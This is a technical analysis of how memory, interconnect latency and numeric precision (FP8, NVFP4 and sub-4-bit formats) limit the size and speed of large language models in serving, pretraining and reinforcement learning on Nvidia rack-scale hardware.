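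Pipelining a model across racks does not reduce the memory each package needs for caches. With four racks, each rack stores the caches for only a quarter of the layers, but the pipeline has to keep four groups of users in progress. A longer pipeline therefore does not help operators who mainly lack memory for long sessions.

A model can therefore be larger than one domain if its users accept the time it takes to read the weights in each domain in turn. Pope expects operators to use little pipelining, perhaps two stages or none, because today's models are small compared with a rack.

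A model can also span domains by spreading the experts of each layer over several racks, which would shorten the read time because the racks would read in parallel. But in a layer split over two racks, half of the expert traffic has to use the slow network, which Pope considers a substantial bottleneck. The added delay grows with the batch. For a model with K3's 92 expert layers and 16 active experts, and with 7,000 two-byte numbers per token, the traffic between two racks would add roughly 4 ms to a pass at 1,400 users per rack and over 20 ms at 8,100. Spreading experts over two racks could therefore be worthwhile with long sessions and small batches. DeepSeek already spreads V3's experts beyond a single domain, and Nesov's bound does not account for this.

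### Network latency

More chips read the weights faster, but they also need more time to coordinate. Erdil models this trade-off for dense models on H100s. Under tensor parallelism, each exchange of partial results takes longer the more chips take part. In the simplest version of the model, the time per token on $G$ chips is

$$2Lrh\left(\sqrt{G} - 1\right) + \frac{P \times b}{G \times B},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $r$ the number of exchanges per layer (four) and $h$ the time for a signal to pass from one chip to the next (one microsecond). The square root appears because the chips divide each matrix along both of its dimensions, so each exchange involves only about $\sqrt{G}$ of them.

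Adding chips shortens the time spent reading weights but lengthens the exchanges between chips, so beyond some number of chips the model runs more slowly, regardless of cost. For Llama 3 70B in BF16, the fastest number is 26. Reading the weights then takes 1.6 ms and the exchanges take 2.6 ms, which allows about 234 tokens per second.

For large models, the shortest possible time per token is approximately

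$$3\,(Lrh)^{2/3}\left(\frac{P \times b}{B}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Doubling the memory bandwidth thus shortens the time by only about 20%. Larger models also tend to have more layers. If $L$ grows with the fourth root of $P$, as it roughly does in one well-known family of dense models, the time grows as $P^{1/6} \times P^{1/3} = P^{1/2}$. A dense model with four times as many parameters then runs at half the speed. Google's PaLM models fit this rule well. The best times for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 ms per token.

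Erdil's full model adds caches, mixtures of experts, limited network bandwidth and more realistic latencies. It assumes that chips sustain only 75% of their rated memory bandwidth and 70% of their rated arithmetic speed. With speculative decoding and weights in FP8, the highest modelled speeds are 189 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, 122 for Llama 3.1 405B and 215 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is the largest of these models but also the fastest, so the square-root rule does not apply to the total parameter count of a mixture of experts.

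The reason is that these speeds are for a single user, and the chips then read only the experts that the router has chosen. With more users, they soon need nearly all of them. If $e$ is the number of experts divided by the number active per token, a batch of $u$ users needs a share of the experts equal to

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right)^{u}.$$

For DeepSeek-V3, $e$ is 32, and the share is already 96% at 100 users. Nesov's assumption that every pass reads all the weights is therefore right for the large batches operators use, but too pessimistic for an expensive service with very few users per batch.

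Erdil points out that an H100 takes 24 ms to read its 80 GB of memory, so a service faster than about 41 tokens per second without speculative decoding could not use more memory. This agrees with the pipeline bound.

### The LIMINAL limit study

Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, built a similar model called LIMINAL to find the limits of decoding on hardware in general. The time for one step is

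$$\max(T_{\text{compute}}, T_{\text{memory}}) + T_{\text{exposed}},$$

where $T_{\text{memory}}$ is the time to read all the weights and caches, and $T_{\text{exposed}}$ is time that the system cannot overlap with other work, mostly spent on synchronising chips. The baseline chip has one compute die with 96 GB of HBM and 4 TB per second of bandwidth, so 128 of them have slightly less bandwidth than a GB300 rack. Weights and caches are in FP8, and there is no speculative decoding. The study assumes near-perfect prefetching and no software overhead.

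The results for a single user with a context of 4,096 tokens, in tokens per second, are:

| Model | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 196 | 661 |

With 16 times as many chips, the smallest model runs about 4 times faster, Llama 3.1 405B 9 times faster and DeepSeek-V3 almost 13 times faster. This supports Pope's argument, because the models that take longest to read gain most from a larger domain. DeepSeek-V3 is the slowest model here but the fastest in Erdil's results, mainly because Davies and colleagues count a full read of its weights even for one user.

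Davies and colleagues also filled the memory with as many users as it could hold. At a context of 128,000 tokens, every user received 41 to 43 tokens per second for all three models and all three system sizes. The read time explains these speeds, because reading 96 GB at 4 TB per second takes 24 ms, which allows 42 steps per second whatever the memory contains.

Arithmetic was rarely the bottleneck. With few users, the chips used 1% or less of their arithmetic capacity, and only a few cases, such as DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short contexts, reached the compute limit. Synchronisation mattered much more. For Llama 3.1 405B on 128 chips, reading memory takes about 0.7 ms per token and synchronisation almost 0.6 ms, so doubling the memory bandwidth would speed up decoding by well under 50%. Even so, 128 chips with slow synchronisation outperformed 8 chips with fast synchronisation over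 much of the range that the study tested with today's memory.

### What the bound leaves out

Nesov's formula counts only memory reads and assumes they run at the rated speed, so its ceiling is too high. If chips sustain 75% of their rated bandwidth, as Erdil assumes, the GB300's read time rises from 36 to 48 ms. One rack with full memory then delivers 62 tokens per second instead of 83, and the ceiling at 20 tokens per second falls from seven racks to five, or 100 trillion parameters. Nesov expects a similar shortfall, from a nominal 80 tokens per second to perhaps 60 in practice. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) proposes measuring the gap by dividing the theoretical read time by the median of 30 timed decoding steps.

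Exchanges between chips also take time, and the two studies differ widely on how much. For a model with 92 layers on a 72-package rack, Erdil's latencies add about 7 ms to each pass, a fifth of the 37.5 ms available at 80 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds per exchange, which would add only 0.4 ms. Their figure comes from other fast interconnects, while Erdil's latencies come from Nvidia's communication software for older systems. Ma and Patterson argue that latency matters more than bandwidth for decoding because decoding sends small, frequent messages, and they recommend network designs with fewer hops.

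Passing a token from one rack to the next also takes time. Pope guesses a few milliseconds per hop but warns that the guess could be off by a factor of ten, and Davies and colleagues assume 0.0001 ms. At 2 ms per hop, a fourth Rubin rack would no longer fit within 37.5 ms. Seven GB300 racks would need 158 ms instead of 144 ms, so the limit at 20 tokens per second would fall from seven racks to six.

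Smaller caches raise this ceiling as well as the capacity ceiling. With compressed attention like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, cache reads would take almost no time, leaving nearly the whole pass for reading weights. The GB300's ceiling would rise from 20 trillion to about 40 trillion parameters at 80 tokens per second, and from 140 trillion to about 160 trillion at 20 tokens per second. The gain is proportionally smaller at the lower speed because a long pipeline already spends most of its time reading weights.

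## Experiments on lower numeric precision

The ceiling of 20 trillion parameters for one GB300 rack assumes that a model works as well with four-bit weights as with 16-bit ones. Experiments on models of up to 550 billion parameters show only small losses in quality at close to four bits, both in serving and in pretraining. But these models need some layers in higher precision, which can raise the average to about five bits and lower the ceiling to about 16 trillion.

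### How a number format spends its bits

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits. For most bit patterns, its value is

$$(-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e - e_0} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^{M}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ the exponent, $m$ the mantissa, $M$ the number of mantissa bits and $e_0$ a constant that allows negative powers of two. Exponent bits widen the range of values and mantissa bits make the steps between them finer. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. E4M3, a common kind of FP8, has 4 and 3. E2M1, the FP4 type in Nvidia's chips, has 2 and 1, which is only enough for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

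The weights in a matrix vary far more than a 4-bit number can represent, so 4-bit formats also store a scale factor for each block of neighbouring values. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 values and a scale that must be a power of two. Nvidia presents its own format, NVFP4, as a training format in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). It uses blocks of 16 values with an FP8 scale per block, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

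For example, suppose the largest weight in a matrix is 1.82 and the largest in one block is 0.78. The block's scale should turn 0.78 into 6, the largest FP4 value, so it has to be 0.78 / 6 = 0.13. NVFP4 stores this as a product of two numbers. The matrix-wide scale is 1.82 / (6 × 448), where 448 is the largest E4M3 value, and the block's own scale is 192, which E4M3 can represent exactly. The chip divides each weight by 0.13 and rounds to the nearest FP4 value. In MXFP4, the scale of 0.13 has to round up to the next power of two, 0.25. Six weights from the block come out as follows:

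| Original weight | Divided by 0.13 | Nearest FP4 value | Weight in NVFP4 | Weight in MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 6.00 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| −0.53 | −4.08 | −4 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| 0.27 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.14 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.125 |
| −0.06 | −0.46 | −0.5 | −0.065 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the coarser scale, the largest weight becomes 3.12 and rounds to 3, so no weight in the block uses the values 4 or 6. One more small weight also rounds to zero.

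The scale factors also take up memory, bringing NVFP4 to 4.5 bits per weight and MXFP4 to 4.25. Half of a GB300 rack therefore holds 17.8 trillion NVFP4 parameters, rather than the 20 trillion it would hold at 4 bits each.

### Serving in four bits

The simplest way to get a 4-bit model is to train it in higher precision and round the weights afterwards, which is called post-training quantization. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports Nvidia's tests of this on a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion total and 55 billion active parameters. Nvidia quantized the routed experts to NVFP4 and the shared experts and Mamba layers to FP8, and left attention in BF16. The Mamba layers replace most of the attention and keep a fixed-size state instead of a growing cache. The quantized model averages 5.03 bits per parameter.

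| Benchmark | What it tests | BF16 | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| BrowseComp | Web research | 44.4 | 41.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 65.4 | 65.5 |

Averaged over 17 scores like these, the quantized model is about half a point worse. Eight scores went up and nine went down. Two of the three largest drops, of 2.5 to 3 points, are on agentic tasks, where a small early error can spoil a long chain of steps. Nvidia ran the two versions on different releases of the serving software, so precision may not explain the whole difference.

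Which layers stay in higher precision matters more than the average number of bits. Nvidia tried five settings averaging from 4.85 to 7.19 bits on an earlier version of the model. Scores were flat from 7.19 down to 5.03 bits, but at 4.85, which also put the Mamba layers in NVFP4, the long-document score fell from 64.7 to 62.3. One method of choosing the scale factors retained 98.5% of the BF16 accuracy at 5.03 bits and 84.7% at 4.85.

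At 5.03 bits per parameter, half of a GB300 rack holds about 16 trillion parameters. A sparser model could be slightly larger. In Kimi K3, only about 2% of the parameters are outside the routed experts, so leaving all of those in BF16 would give an average of 4.7 bits per parameter and a limit of 17 trillion parameters.

Nvidia also compared 4-bit and 8-bit weights on a server with eight H100s. The 4-bit version was as fast or faster across the relevant range of speeds, even though H100s have fast FP8 arithmetic and no FP4 arithmetic. The software has to convert 4-bit weights to BF16 before each multiplication. However, the FP8 weights fill about 84% of the server's memory, leaving roughly 10 GB per chip for caches and other data, compared with 40 GB for the 4-bit version. This keeps the batch too small for the chips to benefit from their faster FP8 arithmetic.

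### Training a model to tolerate rounding

In quantization-aware training, the model trains with rounded weights so that it adapts to the rounding before deployment. The matrix multiplications still run in high precision, so this saves memory when serving the model but doesn't reduce training compute.

The controlled evidence that models trained in lower precision lose less when quantized further comes from much smaller models. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained 465 language models at 3 to 16 bits, most with 30 to 220 million parameters, and then quantized each one further. Nvidia pretrained its 550-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, so the small losses above may understate how much a model of that size trained in BF16 would lose from post-training quantization.

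### Why heavily trained models lose more

Kumar and colleagues also found that rounding hurts a model more the longer it has trained. They fitted the extra loss (the error in predicting text) with

$$\delta = C \times \frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}} \times e^{-P/\gamma},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters, $P$ the number of bits after quantization, and $C$ and the three $\gamma$s are fitted constants. Since $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ are similar, the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as the bits fall. A likely reason is that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight. For a small enough model, additional training data eventually makes the quantized version worse.

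This matters for dense models that developers train far beyond the compute-optimal point. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model was trained on 364 per active parameter but 36 per total parameter. Kumar and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, so which ratio matters is an open question. Each expert trains on only a small share of the tokens, which suggests that the ratio per total parameter matters. If so, models with many rarely used experts should be the easiest to quantize, and they are also the most likely to run out of memory.

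For pretraining itself, the same paper treats low precision as a loss of parameters. A model with $N$ parameters at $P$ bits performs like one with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \left(1 - e^{-P/\bar\gamma}\right)^3$$

parameters. The cube is there because weights, activations (the data passing between layers) and attention each lose something. If the cost of training is proportional to $N \times D \times P$, the best precision comes out at 7 to 8 bits whatever the compute budget. Below 4 bits, the model would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the rounding. The formula also favors size over precision when going from 16 bits to 8. Twice as many parameters at half the bits take up the same memory and reach a lower loss on the same data.

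*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows theoretically that, in a simple statistical model, one common type of rounding error acts like a smaller training set and adds an error that vanishes only at full precision.

Neither result shows whether 4-bit pretraining is worthwhile for a frontier model. Kumar and colleagues tested their predictions only on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, fitted them on integer formats and assumed that speed rises in proportion to the bits saved. Under that assumption FP4 would run twice as fast as FP8, but GB300 chips run it three times as fast. Kumar's team also kept the training method fixed and used none of the techniques that Nvidia later developed for 4-bit training.

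### Pretraining in FP8 and NVFP4

By 2025, developers had widely adopted FP8 for pretraining. Nvidia's FP8 baseline follows the approach of DeepSeek-V3.

Four bits are harder in pretraining than in serving, because the backward pass adds two matrix multiplications per layer, one of which sends the error signal back to the previous layer. Small rounding errors in these steps add up over trillions of tokens. Nvidia's method has four parts:

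- About 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, stay in BF16 or FP8. When every layer was in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss shot up.
- A random Hadamard transform mixes each group of neighbouring values before rounding, so that a single outlier spreads over the group. The mixing cancels out in the multiplication.
- Stochastic rounding sends a gradient value of 2.25 to 2 three times out of four and to 3 otherwise, so the errors average out to zero.
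- Weights share a scale across blocks of 16 by 16, so that the forward and backward passes work with identical rounded weights.

Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in its 4-bit format, NVFP4. The loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 model, but its average on coding tests was 56.7% against 59.5%. Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap in loss. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% and used higher precision for 6% of the total computation.

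Closing the gap in loss takes more compute. On an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 ended with about 2.5% higher loss than BF16 and NVFP4 with about 1.5% higher loss, and the MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If each percentage point always requires about the same proportional increase in tokens, closing a 0.4% gap would take roughly 13% more tokens.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training*, combined techniques from several groups and trained two models for a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter dense model and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. But the dense model diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used NVFP4. The ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and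 weaker methods often looked better early on. Researchers can therefore use short experiments to rule out methods that fail outright, but not to predict which will hold up in a full training run.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The engineers noticed that more and more weight gradients were exactly zero, because values that BF16 could still represent were too small for NVFP4. By the end, this affected 7% of the parameters. They tried switching to 8 bits late in training, which improved the loss but not the benchmark scores, so the final model used NVFP4 throughout.

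Nvidia trained the 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. To measure the effect of precision, it copied the model at three points during training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses with those of the NVFP4 run. The losses differed by less than 0.4% on average. This is weaker evidence than a full BF16 run would give, because each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in NVFP4.

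The run also diverged twice. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, happened because Nvidia had tried to reduce network traffic by summing some gradients in BF16 instead of 32 bits. Nvidia never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not stop it, which suggests that four-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause, though it can't rule out damage from earlier training. Nvidia worked around the problem by starting the final phase of training early and cutting the run short at 20 trillion tokens.

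| Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | NVFP4 loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 run | Under 1.2% |
| 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 run | Just over 1.5% |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 run | Under 0.81% |
| 550 billion | 20 trillion | BF16 continuations | Under 0.4% |

Nvidia staff took part in all of these experiments, and the company sells the chips that make FP4 fast. It has released the weights of its large models, so others can check the benchmark scores but not the gaps in loss.

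### Two ceilings at once

Lower precision raises both memory and compute limits because it shrinks the weights and speeds up the arithmetic. On Nvidia's current Blackwell generation, FP8 is twice as fast as BF16. FP4 is four times as fast as BF16 on a GB200 and six times as fast on a GB300.

Pretraining in NVFP4 delivers only the second benefit. The chip rounds the weights for each multiplication but keeps 32-bit copies of the weights, gradients, and optimizer data, so training needs nearly as much memory as before. The memory saving comes when the developer serves the model.

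The layers that stay in BF16 also reduce the speed-up. If 15% of the arithmetic runs in BF16 and the rest in FP4, a GB300 is at best 3.4 times as fast as in pure BF16 and 1.7 times as fast as in pure FP8. With all the arithmetic in FP4, it would be up to six times as fast as in pure BF16.

This matters even more on Rubin, the next generation. A Rubin package performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8 and about 4 × 10¹⁵ in BF16, a ratio of 4.4, compared with 2 on earlier chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin's arithmetic units double Blackwell's throughput in both FP8 and FP4. If BF16 throughput did not also double, the ratio would rise from 2 to 4, close to the rated 4.4.

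A developer who trains in BF16 on Rubin therefore gives up more than three quarters of its FP8 speed. Keeping sensitive layers in BF16 also slows four-bit training. With FP4 twice as fast as FP8, a run with 15% of its arithmetic in BF16 would be about 4.1 times as fast as pure BF16, slightly slower than pure FP8. With those layers in FP8 instead, it would be 7.6 times as fast as pure BF16. Nvidia's original method allows either format for these layers, but the company's large models mostly used BF16. Four-bit pretraining on Rubin will be worthwhile only if FP8 proves precise enough for the sensitive layers.

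### Room below four bits

Rubin can also read weights stored in 3.125 bits each. Each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values, and each block of 512 weights has its own table, which adds 0.125 bits per weight. The eight values can be chosen to match where a block's weights cluster, whereas FP4 has fixed steps. But all 512 weights share one table, while NVFP4 has a separate scale for every 16.

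Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3's weights would shrink from 1,488 GB in MXFP4 to 1,094 GB in a format that the chip converts to FP8 by lookup before multiplying. The largest model whose weights fit in half of a Rubin rack's 20 TB would grow from 17.8 trillion parameters in NVFP4 to 25.6 trillion. Arithmetic would be no faster than in FP8, so the format would raise only the memory ceiling, by at most 1.4-fold, compared with 3.6-fold for moving from BF16 to NVFP4.

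Whether large models keep their quality at three bits is unknown. Ibarra and colleagues give no accuracy results and expect the outcome to depend on how developers fit the tables and which layers they leave in higher precision. Other evidence is discouraging, because rounding damage grows exponentially as the number of bits falls, and Nvidia's large model lost accuracy on long documents between 5.03 and 4.85 bits. Using three bits for experts and higher precision for sensitive layers seems plausible, but going down to two bits does not.

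### How long adoption takes

Past number formats took three to four years to be widely adopted, according to Epoch AI, and FP8 fits that pattern. Researchers, most of them at Nvidia, set out FP8 formats for deep learning in 2022. Meta still trained Llama 3 in BF16 in 2024, but in September 2025 Nvidia described FP8 training as widely adopted.

Nvidia announced Blackwell, its first chip generation with FP4 arithmetic, in 2024 and began shipping it in racks in 2025. The same delay would make 4-bit pretraining common between 2027 and 2029. Lower precision can spread faster in serving, because a developer can quantize a finished model in hours and compare it with the original, whereas a failure in 4-bit pretraining may show up only after trillions of tokens. Nvidia's engineers quantized the 550-billion-parameter model in 45 minutes on 16 chips.

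## Memory and network limits on training

Training takes 12 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, 24 to 32 times as much as FP4 weights take in serving. Large clusters have far more HBM than this requires, so memory capacity alone does not limit pretraining. Traffic between experts is a tighter constraint. Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, is also limited by the same read times as serving.

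### What training stores

The backward pass computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

| Stored item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Working weights in BF16 | 2 |
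| Gradients in BF16 | 2 |
| Master weights in 32 bits | 4 |
| Adam's two averages, in BF16 or 32 bits | 4 or 8 |
| Total | 12 or 16 |

The master weights need 32 bits because each update is tiny. Neighbouring BF16 numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8%, so rounding would erase a change of 0.01%.

Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software, typically keeps the gradients in 32 bits too, which adds two bytes per parameter. Its engineers' paper, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026), gives the memory for each copy of a model as $6 + 12/d$ bytes per parameter, or $6 + 8/d$ with the averages in BF16, where $d$ is the number of copies that train in parallel on different data. Each copy needs its own working weights and gradients, which take six bytes, but the copies share one set of master weights and averages.

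Training must also store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass reuses. They grow with the number of layers and the amount of text each chip processes at once, but adding experts barely changes them. For DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 on 256 GPUs, Yan and colleagues calculate that each GPU holds 131 GB of activations, 36 GB of weights and gradients, and 32 GB of master weights and averages. More than half of the 36 GB is duplicated, because every GPU keeps its own copy of the attention blocks and shared experts for its layers.

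The total of 199.5 GB fits on a GB300 package but not on an H100, which has 80 GB. But activations are easy to shrink. Reordering one multiplication saves 26 GB, because the chip no longer has to keep the experts' outputs. Discarding some easily computed results and recomputing them in the backward pass saves another 42 GB and adds less than 5% to the arithmetic. With these and other savings, the model trains on H100s.

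### A model with 10 trillion parameters

At 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters needs 120 to 160 TB of memory, which is the HBM capacity of 6 to 8 GB300 racks. If activations take up half of the memory, the model needs 12 to 16 racks. A one-gigawatt data centre has room for roughly 5,000 racks, so it could train more than 300 copies of this model at once.

Pretraining can also use much longer pipelines than serving, because nobody waits for an individual token. DeepSeek-V3's training steps each took about 20 seconds, according to Zhao and colleagues, while a service delivering 80 tokens per second has 37.5 ms for each pass.

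### Bytes per token

Most of the traffic in pretraining is light enough for the scale-out network. At the end of each step, the copies of the model add up their gradients. If each copy of the 10-trillion-parameter model occupies 12 racks, each package must send about 90 GB, which takes just under a second at 0.1 TB per second. Traffic between pipeline stages is smaller still, at about 14 KB per token in each direction.

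The exchange between experts is much heavier. Each expert layer needs a dispatch, which sends the tokens to their experts, and a combine, which returns the results. The backward pass repeats both in reverse. The traffic per token per layer is therefore roughly

$$2 \times K \times h \times (b_1 + b_2) \times \frac{G-1}{G} \ \text{bytes},$$

where $K$ is the number of experts per token, $h$ the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, $b_1$ and $b_2$ the bytes per number in the dispatch and the combine, and $G$ the number of packages that share the layer's experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 8 routed experts per token and lists of 7,168 numbers, and it uses one byte per number in the dispatch and two in the combine. This gives about 340 KB per token per layer, or 20 MB per token over the model's 58 expert layers.

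Spreading the experts over more packages hardly changes this volume, but it can push the traffic from fast links onto slow ones. Yan and colleagues timed the dispatch of 4,096 tokens with software that Nvidia optimised for this exchange:

| Packages sharing the experts | GB200 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39 ms | 0.66 ms |
| 16 | 0.58 ms | 1.49 ms |
| 32 | 0.61 ms | 3.06 ms |
| 64 | 0.68 ms | 4.63 ms |

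All 64 GB200 packages fit in one rack, while 64 H100s occupy eight servers. The H100 is 1.7 times slower than the GB200 within a single server but almost seven times slower across eight. Before further optimisation, the data exchanges between GPUs take about 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time within a rack and 40 to 60% between eight-GPU servers.

Results on other hardware also suggest that communication between machines limits training. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) reports that communication between devices dominated training time, and that sending data between servers once, then sorting it within each server, raised throughput by about 15%. In the tests described in *X-MoE* (2025), which ran on the American supercomputer Frontier, exchange times were fairly stable up to 256 GPUs, the most that one rack holds, and rose sharply beyond that. The paper suggests that the cause may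 be congestion from other users' jobs, which would matter less on a cluster used by a single developer.

Developers can also change the model to reduce the traffic. Nvidia's two large Nemotron models compress each token's list before the dispatch and expand it after the combine, so a fourfold compression cuts the traffic to a quarter.

### One layer per rack

Yan and colleagues also advise sending only pipeline traffic between racks. Each layer must then fit in one rack, which limits model size. Suppose activations take up half of a GB300 rack's memory and 50 copies of the model share the master weights and averages. Each copy then needs 6.24 bytes per parameter, so one rack can hold a layer of 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model with 100 such layers would have 160 trillion parameters, and its 50 copies would fill 5,000 racks.

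This estimate is rough because a pipeline of 100 racks would spend time filling and emptying at every step, and would need a lot of text in progress to keep all the racks busy. Still, the limit is eight times the 20 trillion parameters that one of these racks can serve at 80 tokens per second, and slightly above the 140 trillion that a pipeline of racks can serve at 20 tokens per second.

### How DeepSeek-V3 trained on small servers

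DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. The GPUs sat in servers of eight, and each had about 200 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth in each direction and 50 GB per second of InfiniBand. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the pipeline had 16 stages, and the experts of each layer were spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Communication took about as long as computation.

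DeepSeek reduced traffic between servers by restricting the router to choose each token's eight experts from at most four servers. It also sent the token's data over InfiniBand only once to each server, where NVLink passed it to the right GPUs. InfiniBand therefore carries at most four copies of a token instead of up to eight.

The other measure was DualPipe, a schedule that pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that a GPU can compute for one while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek reports that this can overlap all of the expert traffic with computation. But moving the data occupied up to 20 of each GPU's processor blocks, and the GPUs still spent about a tenth of their time waiting for the pipeline to fill or empty.

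The training speed comes to about 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. Nvidia's own tests on 1,024 H100s, which have more than twice the NVLink bandwidth, reached 1,412, so good software can evidently make up for much of a slow network. Nvidia's comparison of its own systems suggests the same. On DeepSeek-V3, a GB200 was 2.8 times as fast as an H100, but the GB200's rated FP8 speed is 2.5 times as high, so only a small part of the gain can come from its larger NVLink domain.

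Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, nevertheless asked hardware makers for several changes:

- a single communication system covering both the fast links and the network between servers, so that software no longer has to manage the hand-over
- a separate processor for network traffic, which would free the GPU's processor blocks for arithmetic
- hardware that copies a token's data to several experts and adds up their replies on the way back
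- compression built into the network
- memory stacked directly on the compute die, for more bandwidth

GB300 racks meet part of this list, since their NVLink switches can add up data as it passes through.

### The GB300 record

In June 2026, NVIDIA reported pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs in GB300 racks at 6,338 tokens per second per GPU. That is 1,648 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) per GPU, about a third of the rated FP8 speed. These are the vendor's figures for its own hardware and software.

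NVIDIA compares the record with 606 TFLOP/s in earlier GB200 results and calls the gain roughly threefold in one generation. Most of the gain comes from software. When Yan and colleagues tested both systems with similar software, the GB200 reached 1,048 TFLOP/s and the GB300 1,233, a difference of 18%. Speed on the GB300 rose from 1,088 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in six months, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*.

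Nvidia's engineers removed the CPU from the training loop, moved attention to FP8 and overlapped nearly all expert traffic with computation. They also credit the GB300's larger memory, which leaves room for the buffers these techniques need and lets them split the model over fewer chips.

At 6,338 tokens per second and 20 MB per token, each package has to send about 125 GB of expert traffic per second. NVLink can carry 900 GB per second in each direction, but the scale-out network can carry only 100 GB, so a training run at this speed can't send all of its expert traffic between racks. But with DeepSeek's method of sending each token across once, a layer split over two racks would need only about 16 GB per second. Keeping each layer in one rack is easiest, but bandwidth doesn't strictly require it.

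Adding racks slows each GPU only slightly at first. Nvidia reports that when a cluster grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, each GPU kept 98.5% of its speed. Companies have tested larger clusters in MLPerf, a benchmark suite in which they train models to a fixed quality under common rules. The cloud provider CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target quality in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs and 2.02 minutes on 8,192, so four times as many GPUs were 2.7 times as fast.

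That shortfall may not be due to the network. Large clusters process bigger batches, which often need more text in total to reach the same quality. Training settings can also matter a great deal in these short tests. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the server maker HPE describes cutting the time to train a 405-billion-parameter model on one rack from 475 to 50 minutes by changing the batch size and the warm-up period. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) points out that every DeepSeek-V3 entry ran on Nvidia hardware, so there are no rival systems to compare with.

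### Reinforcement learning and serving speed

After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks such as fixing software bugs, a grader scores the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. SemiAnalysis credits this phase with much of current models' agentic coding ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the returns from reinforcement learning to those from pretraining, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time.

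Unlike in pretraining, the model has to write this text itself, so the limits on decoding speed apply. Yan and colleagues give maximum attempt lengths of 128,000 or a million tokens, with averages of a quarter to half the maximum.

An attempt of 128,000 tokens, all generated by the model, takes 27 minutes at 80 tokens per second and 107 minutes at 20. Running thousands of attempts at once doesn't make any of them finish sooner. If training needs 1,000 rounds and each round has to wait for attempts of this length, generation alone takes 19 days at the higher speed and 74 days at the lower one. A 140-trillion-parameter model on GB300 racks would run at the lower speed. Its developer might be able to pretrain it, but would wait about four times as long for each round of reinforcement learning as with a 20-trillion-parameter model.

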